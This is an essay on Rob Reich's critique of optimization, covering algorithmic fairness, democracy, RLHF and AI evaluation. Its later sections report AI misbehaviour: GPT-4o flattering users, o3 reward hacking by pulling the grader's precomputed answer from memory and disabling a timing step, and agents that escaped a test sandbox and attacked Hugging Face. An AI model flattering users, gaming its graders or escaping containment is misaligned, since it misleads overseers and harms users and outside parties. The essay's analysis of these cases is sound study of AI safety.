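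The theorem grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labeled high-risk, compared with 23% of white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that it predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. They could both be right because the groups had different base rates of reoffending, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the Florida data that Chouldechova examined. Kearns and Roth point out that risk tools use arrests as a proxy for crime, and heavier policing of Black neighborhoods produces more arrests for the same behavior. Part of the gap in base rates may therefore be a fault in the data, which neither standard of fairness would repair.

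Researchers are still looking for ways around the theorem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal PPV can coexist when people change their behavior in response to the rule, since base rates are then no longer fixed. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), however, proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair, because groups can always differ in some way the list doesn't cover.

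None of this settles which standard a court should adopt. Kleinberg and his coauthors expressly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *What is “Fair”?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the statistician Richard Berk and his coauthors, who leave the choice to stakeholders, "not criminologists, not statisticians, and not computer scientists". An optimizer could still propose assigning a weight to the harm of each new crime and each needless detention, then minimizing the total. This would produce a single cutoff for everybody, with unequal error rates. But it assumes that only the total harm matters and not who bears it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

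### The same problem in the classroom

Reich and Sahami taught all this at Stanford in January 2026. On one slide, an imaginary computer scientist offers to satisfy every definition of fairness with a deep neural network. The next line is an apology, followed by the theorem showing that this is impossible. Kearns requires the same paper in his University of Pennsylvania course, *Ethical Algorithm Design*, so the two camps agree about the mathematics. In an earlier class, Reich and Sahami asked students to compare ways of grading them: on a curve, against a fixed standard, by improvement or by hours worked. Each method treats like students alike, but depends on a view of which students are alike. According to the slides, choosing that view "is not a question of math!"

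A later lecture covers hiring. American guidance treats a protected group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of another group's. In Reich and Sahami's example, an employer hires 1 of 34 non-white applicants (3%) and 10 of 43 white applicants (23%), a ratio of 13%. The slides then show a design for hiring software that raises the ratio by dropping features from its model, under the heading "Fairness Optimized?" The doubt in that heading seems justified, because an employer could reach 80% this way without learning why it had been turning good people down. That would be an example of Goodhart's law applied to a fairness rule.

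The Washington Free Beacon complained that the book's only answer to 21 definitions of fairness is that we must pay attention to what fairness means in particular contexts. The course is more specific about how to decide, giving students five criteria for judging an algorithm in the justice system (efficiency, fairness, transparency, due process and privacy), but it doesn't rank them. According to the slides, deciding what fairness requires "demands engagement in politics".

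### Was democracy meant to optimize?

Reich thinks the worst effect of the optimization mindset is that it turns people against that kind of politics. His main evidence is a private dinner for founders, investors, researchers from a secretive laboratory and two professors. According to Time, the host asked what a new state would be like if its purpose were "to maximize science and tech progress". Reich asked whether it would be a democracy, and was told that it would need "a beneficent technocrat in charge" because democracy "is too slow". Reich told the audience at Unfinished that nearly everyone at the table agreed, and that someone suggested using Google's hiring test as the test for citizenship.

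The story is a good one, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single witness and names no one. The host's question also set the objective in advance. People who have agreed to maximize scientific progress will naturally see elections as a hindrance, and they might answer differently about the country they live in.

In the interview with Stanford HAI, Reich responds to the dinner guests that democracy is a way of "fairly refereeing and resolving the disagreements" among citizens with different values, and that its institutions were never meant to optimize. In Metacast's *Computer Science is Not A Value Neutral Enterprise feat. Rob Reich*, he said that engineers who miss this see no reason to be attached to democracy as such, because it is "so suboptimal".

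Many philosophers have defended democracy by its results, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy treats this as one of two main families of justification. John Stuart Mill argued that representative government protects people's interests and improves their characters. Amartya Sen observed that functioning democracies with a free press don't have major famines. The Marquis de Condorcet had a mathematical argument: if 101 voters each have a 60% chance of picking the right answer, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Richard Arneson goes furthest, holding that democracy is justified only if it produces better results than any feasible alternative.

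So "never" is too strong as a matter of history. Reich also has to answer David Estlund's objection that tossing a coin would also settle disagreements fairly, and much faster than an election. Hardly anyone wants to be governed by coin toss, which suggests that we expect more of democracy than a fair way to settle disagreements. Even Reich's allies slip into arguing from results. At Unfinished, the journalist Nabiha Syed recalled that her father, an engineer, once asked a judge why a trial had taken five days when one would have done. The judge asked whether, with his own freedom at stake, he would want efficiency or "getting it right". That reply defends slow trials on the ground that they produce better verdicts.

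Still, enough of Reich's argument holds to answer the dinner guests. Condorcet's voters are looking for a right answer that exists before they vote, but people who disagree about calibration and equal error rates disagree about what a right answer would be, and a technocrat can't start optimizing until somebody settles that. Mill or Arneson could accept this and add that rulers who can't lose an election have less reason to care about everyone's interests. But Reich's suggestion that results are beside the point fails. If a technocracy left people freer and better off by their own standards, Reich would have to explain what they had lost. He would presumably say an equal voice, which is a serious answer, but he needs to argue for it.

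In 2018 California Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 10, a law to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, but voters overturned it in 2020 by rejecting Proposition 25. The bail bond industry spent millions leading the campaign against the law. Reich and Sahami tell students that Human Rights Watch and the California NAACP also opposed it. The state therefore kept cash bail, under which, as their course describes it, a poor person charged with a minor offense goes to jail while a rich person charged with a serious one pays and goes home. Someone who cares only about fair procedure should accept that result, unless the industry's money made the procedure unfair.

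### Remedies and reviewers

In the interview with Stanford HAI, Reich called for a comprehensive federal privacy law, antitrust action against the largest companies, and independent audits of algorithms, especially those that public institutions use. He dismissed the advice to delete Facebook, comparing it to telling someone who complains about potholes to stop driving.

Reich and Sahami's course has since included evidence that audits are hard to get right. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. *Null Compliance* (2024), a paper by Wright and colleagues assigned in the course, checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The lecture on auditing also describes an experiment by Duflo and colleagues on pollution inspections. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, but became more truthful when they were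 paid from a common pool.

Reviewers mostly preferred the book's diagnosis to its proposed fixes. Frank Rose, in The Wall Street Journal's *After the Disruption* (2021), found most of the fixes "so high-minded and general" that he wondered whether they would work. He also thought the book unfair to technologists, since employees at Google and Facebook had tried to get their companies to deal with harassment and toxic content. Reich partly answered the complaint about generality, though not in reply to Rose, when he said at Unfinished that there is no blueprint and that regulation will be "an ongoing series of challenges". Rose comes close to the same view when he writes that solutions will be less about utopia than about "setting parameters to make sure certain things don't happen", which an engineer would call constraints.

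Reboot, a newsletter by young technologists, published a friendlier review by a former teaching assistant in computer science at Brown. The reviewer agreed with the policies but thought the book underestimated how fiercely companies fight them. When Australia proposed new rules in 2021, Google threatened to shut down its search engine there and Facebook removed Australian news pages, and the companies got the rules weakened. This is a problem for an account of democracy as a referee, because some companies are powerful enough to change the rules.

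A review in the Washington Free Beacon objects to leaving these decisions to government. The reviewer argues that regulators can optimize as mindlessly as engineers, citing a California law on gig work that many of the workers opposed, and charges that Reich and his co-authors still want rule by experts, as long as the experts work for the government. The sharpest criticism concerns the book's proposals on speech, which include laws against trolling and limits on how far some false posts can spread. The book also says governments must balance free expression against other goals. The reviewer answers that free expression, outside strict bounds, "is not the government's to police".

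The review's point is stronger than its tone suggests. A constitutional right constrains democracy itself, because it binds lawmakers whatever most voters want, and Reich's picture of citizens weighing every value against every other leaves little room for such a right. But the First Amendment restrains the government, not Facebook, so it doesn't apply to his complaint that Mark Zuckerberg is the "unelected governor" of what more than three billion people may say there.

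## Rewards and metrics in AI systems

*System Error* came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and most of its examples are apps and social networks. But its authors also applied their argument to AI, writing in Time that trade-offs between values end up "encoded in some way into the objective functions that are optimized". In the slides for a *CS 182* lecture that Sahami gave in January 2026, he and Reich list coding decisions with social consequences, including machine-learning objective functions, search rankings and social-network recommendations. They add that programmers often don't consider the consequences when they write the code.

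In their summary of System Error for the Next Big Idea Club, Reich and his coauthors describe a résumé-screening tool that Amazon began building in 2014. The tool learned from earlier applicants which résumés had led to a job, and it marked down those that included the word "women". Amazon couldn't remove every bias and scrapped the project. Reich and his coauthors blame biased data, but the target was also a bad proxy, since the people a company hired in the past are not necessarily those who would do the job best.

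Otherwise, their summary of the book's lessons on AI is mostly about jobs, and Reich's 2026 interview on the podcast Pretrained was about policy, education and the corporate structures of AI companies. Reich and Sahami teach their students how companies train chatbots, but mostly other people have applied the bad-proxy argument to that training.

### Training a chatbot on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, which is a poor proxy for being useful. In an example from Reich and Sahami, someone asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old, which were a reasonable continuation of the text but not an answer. InstructGPT, the version OpenAI announced in January 2022, generated an explanation that people went to the moon and took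 pictures.

The difference came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase a score, called the reward, which CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* describes as one form of objective function. In RLHF, the score comes from people's judgments:

1. People compare answers. OpenAI's labelers wrote some good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request.
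2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The usual formula for the second step is:

P(a labeler prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

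If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that 73% of labelers will choose A. With a two-point lead, it predicts 88%. In the third step, designers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

maximize the average of *r* − *β* × (distance from the original model)

A larger *β* keeps the chatbot closer to the way it wrote before this training.

Each step relies on a proxy. The first uses a labeler's choice as a proxy for what would help the user, but a labeler who can't check a legal citation may choose the answer that sounds more confident. The second uses a predicted score in place of the labeler's choice, even for answers unlike any that people ranked. The third uses closeness to the original model as a proxy for where the score is reliable. Without the penalty for moving away from that model, training would tend to find answers that the reward model overrates, an example of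 Goodhart's law. Reich and Sahami note that developers now often use direct preference optimization instead, which trains the chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers. This method needs no separate reward model, but it still depends on somebody's choice between two answers.

### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

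OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

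A new signal can do this even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a bad business plan, and two possible answers get these invented scores:

| | Primary score | Thumbs-up score | Total with thumbs weighted 0.25 | Total with thumbs weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1.30 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.825 | 1.50 |

The flattering answer gets the higher total score once the thumbs-up weight is above 0.5, even though the candid answer still has the higher primary score. The problem is similar to choosing the weights in a social media feed.

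OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to test this. It also thinks other changes, including one to the model's memory of past conversations, may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The account is more reliable on how OpenAI decided to launch. The update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It relied on the test results and the users' response, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

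This is one of the best documented cases of the problem described in *System Error*. But OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company failed to measure a value it had written down. That is closer to Rhinehart leaving iron out of his first Soylent recipe than to his leaving out pleasure and company. OpenAI also noticed the problem within days. It plans to improve its tests, as an engineer would expect, but it also promised to block a launch on qualitative grounds even when the metrics look good. With that promise, OpenAI clearly admitted that some judgments shouldn't wait for a number, which supports Reich's critique.

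Better measurement of users' preferences would not have prevented sycophancy. A Stanford-led study in *Science* found some sycophancy in all 11 of the leading AI systems it tested (Fortune, 2026). In the study, which had about 2,400 participants, the AI systems affirmed users 49% more than other humans did on social questions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). People preferred and had more trust in chatbots that justified their convictions. Researchers quoted in *Time* found that flattery also made people less likely to admit they were wrong and less willing to repair a quarrel. They think users' preference for flattery gives companies an incentive to train sycophantic models.

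If that is right, a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would still reward flattery. Calling this an error requires judging that people are better off with an answer they like less. Most of us would probably make that judgment when the answer is about a bad business plan, but users didn't make it when they pressed the button.

### High scores without the work

In reward hacking, an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Sometimes it does not do the task at all, whereas a sycophantic chatbot still gives its raters something they like.

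METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave several models automatically scored programming and research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks (30%), but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks (0.7%). The rates probably differ because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. One of those tasks was to make a program faster. The code o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled a step that the grader needed to time the program properly.

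These counts cover only the cheating that METR detected, so the true rates may be higher. They also come from tasks with a perfectly clear goal, a faster program, which the score still failed to capture. Designers can respond by hiding the scoring code or by having someone read what the model did. The optimizer in this case is software, so its behavior can't be blamed on a mindset learned in an undergraduate algorithms course. That suggests the trouble with proxies comes from strong optimization itself, and that much of it would remain even if engineers' attitudes changed.

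In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Reich discussed the attack that September with two Stanford colleagues, in an event described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* The computer scientist Diyi Yang said that researchers already knew about reward hacking, but that the scale and complexity of the coordination were new. Reich was more worried by what looked like deliberate deception, because no mature science could explain it. In an interview with Pinney, he said that an escape-proof sandbox (a sealed test environment) would be a "band-aid". He thought it better to speed up the practice of AI measurement and give policymakers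 better tools for understanding these systems.

Reich has a point, because a stronger sandbox wouldn't explain why the agents attacked, and companies want to use agents outside sandboxes. But if METR is right about the motive, the agents were targeting the measurement itself. A test score means little if the system being tested can reach the grader, so good measurement also requires a good sandbox.

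### Yardsticks for governing AI

Governments and companies increasingly want numbers for deciding what AI developers may do. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the yardstick they suggested was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_N, then:

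perplexity = (1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N))^(1/N)

If a model assigns two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity is attractive because it takes little computing power to calculate and comes from the same probabilities as the error measure in a well-known 2020 paper on scaling, which found that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote that paper and co-founded Anthropic, nevertheless objected to the proposal within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push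 companies toward more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore hold its model's perplexity steady while adding abilities that perplexity doesn't measure. Altman and Brockman meant to use perplexity as a constraint, but constraining a proxy can fail in much the same way as optimizing one.

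Tests of whether models pursue the goals their developers intended have a similar weakness. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

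LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and argues that for sufficiently complex goals, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle. He reasons that we could use any reliable measure of the gap between a proxy and its goal to design a better proxy. His conclusion seems too strong. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but they couldn't have scored the enormous number of answers that training requires. A measure can be good enough for an occasional check but too slow to train on, and keeping it out of training also protects it from Goodhart's law.

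Reich's work since the book has largely been about checks of this kind. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about his months at the US AI Safety Institute, Reich (2025) said the institute wanted tests of capabilities and risks that others could repeat. He compared red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, to throwing spaghetti at a wall, because each company makes up its own version. A shared method would let outsiders compare the results.

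Testing whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon is consistent with the book's critique of engineers who reach for metrics. The book objects to people who maximize a number and forget what it stands for, and such a test maximizes nothing. Whether a model gives that help is also a much narrower question than whether a social network has brought people together. Reich said he often worried that the public would treat the institute's tests as certifying that a model was safe, when they covered only a few specific risks. On a slide for his course, Reich and Sahami also quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who calls testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

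Reich relies on professional norms as well as tests. In the same talk, he called AI an immature profession and compared it with biomedicine, where conferences and journals excluded a Chinese researcher after he edited the genes of human embryos. Reich asked whether anyone could name an AI developer who had lost their career for breaking a professional norm but no law. He urged his audience to run for the boards of the big AI conferences, where researchers make their reputations.

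The tension returns once a test has consequences, because a developer whose model must pass before release has a reason to train it for the test. Reich's concern about certificates is how the public interprets the results, and he would need a further argument about how companies prepare for the tests. Independent testers who keep their methods private and change them often would help.

Reich has a connection to one such organization, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A slide from his course names him among its people but doesn't give his role. In a fundraising appeal, Transluce presents its work as democratic oversight of AI and says it can put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, 6% from those of OpenAI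 employees, and none directly from AI developers. The policy gives donors no editorial control and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. By November 2026 Transluce had done no paid evaluations.

These terms are better than those of the pollution auditors in Duflo's experiment who worked for the factories they inspected, and Transluce publishes its figures. But more than a third of its income came from people whose employers it may have to criticize. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science. The word "democratic" should also be used with care, because no voter chose Transluce or its donors. Transluce can supply the facts a democracy needs to make a decision, but this is a more modest role than refereeing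 between citizens' values.

### Whose goals should AI pursue?

People use the term "alignment problem" for two different difficulties. One is that an AI system can pursue a score that fails to capture what its designers meant, as o3 did. The other is that a system can do exactly what its designers meant, and other people can object that nobody consulted them. Better reward design helps with the first. Reich's argument about democracy concerns the choice of values, so it would apply just as much if engineers had never written a faulty reward.

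In one of their lectures, Reich and Sahami use the example of a self-driving car that must either hit five pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. In research published in 2016, Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice the passenger to save more lives. The same people preferred to ride in a car that always protected its passengers, and they disapproved of regulations that would require the sacrifice. Engineers could program either car flawlessly, but they can't find the right choice by measuring preferences more accurately, because the preferences conflict, even within one person. Reich and Sahami tell students that society must settle such trade-offs and agree on who benefits and who bears the harm.

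Chatbots raise the same question less dramatically. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". A setting can satisfy both a user who wants blunt criticism and one who wants encouragement, but it doesn't solve the problem of the car, where one person's choice can kill somebody else.

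LaCroix, a researcher at Durham University, develops this distinction into a theory. He borrows from economics, where a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. Alignment can fail because the objective is a bad proxy, because people can't see or check what the system is doing, or because the system's many principals want different things. Those principals include developers, users and people who never chose to deal with the system. Fixing one problem may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For example, consulting more people can make the objective harder to write. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance rather than engineering alone, and that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

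Many alignment researchers would start with a different problem. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and joined the US AI Safety Institute on the same day as Reich, defined an aligned system in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018) as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. He deliberately left open who the operator should be and whether the operator wants good things. Someone who takes this view can argue that most of the work needed is technical, because a vote on the goals won't achieve much until engineers can make a powerful system reliably pursue any chosen goal. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for putting technical work first, since presumably no faction at OpenAI or anywhere else wanted its agents to carry it out.

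Technical methods can also deal with some disagreement. Standard RLHF pulls a model toward average preferences, which LaCroix criticizes for smoothing over legitimate differences. But he also describes "jury learning", which models each evaluator's judgment separately, and the Habermas Machine, an AI system meant to approximate democratic deliberation among people who disagree. In assistance games, another approach he discusses, the AI system starts out uncertain about what a person wants and must infer it from limited signals. Such tools can show a developer what would follow from listening to different groups, but someone still has to decide whose judgments to include.

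LaCroix cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a case where alignment was comparatively easy because it had a precise objective and few people had a direct stake in the result. He expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people. That seems plausible, but he presents it as a hypothesis and doesn't test it.

LaCroix's framework also poses a problem for Reich. Some philosophers argue that a system counts as aligned if people set its objectives through a fair procedure, even when they still disagree about values. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure can reduce conflict over authority but does nothing to make the proxy accurate or the system's behavior visible. An elected assembly could choose a chatbot's values after an exemplary debate, and training could still produce a chatbot that flatters its users. Reich's question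 would remain even if the technical work succeeded, because the more reliably a system pursues its goal, the more power belongs to whoever sets that goal.
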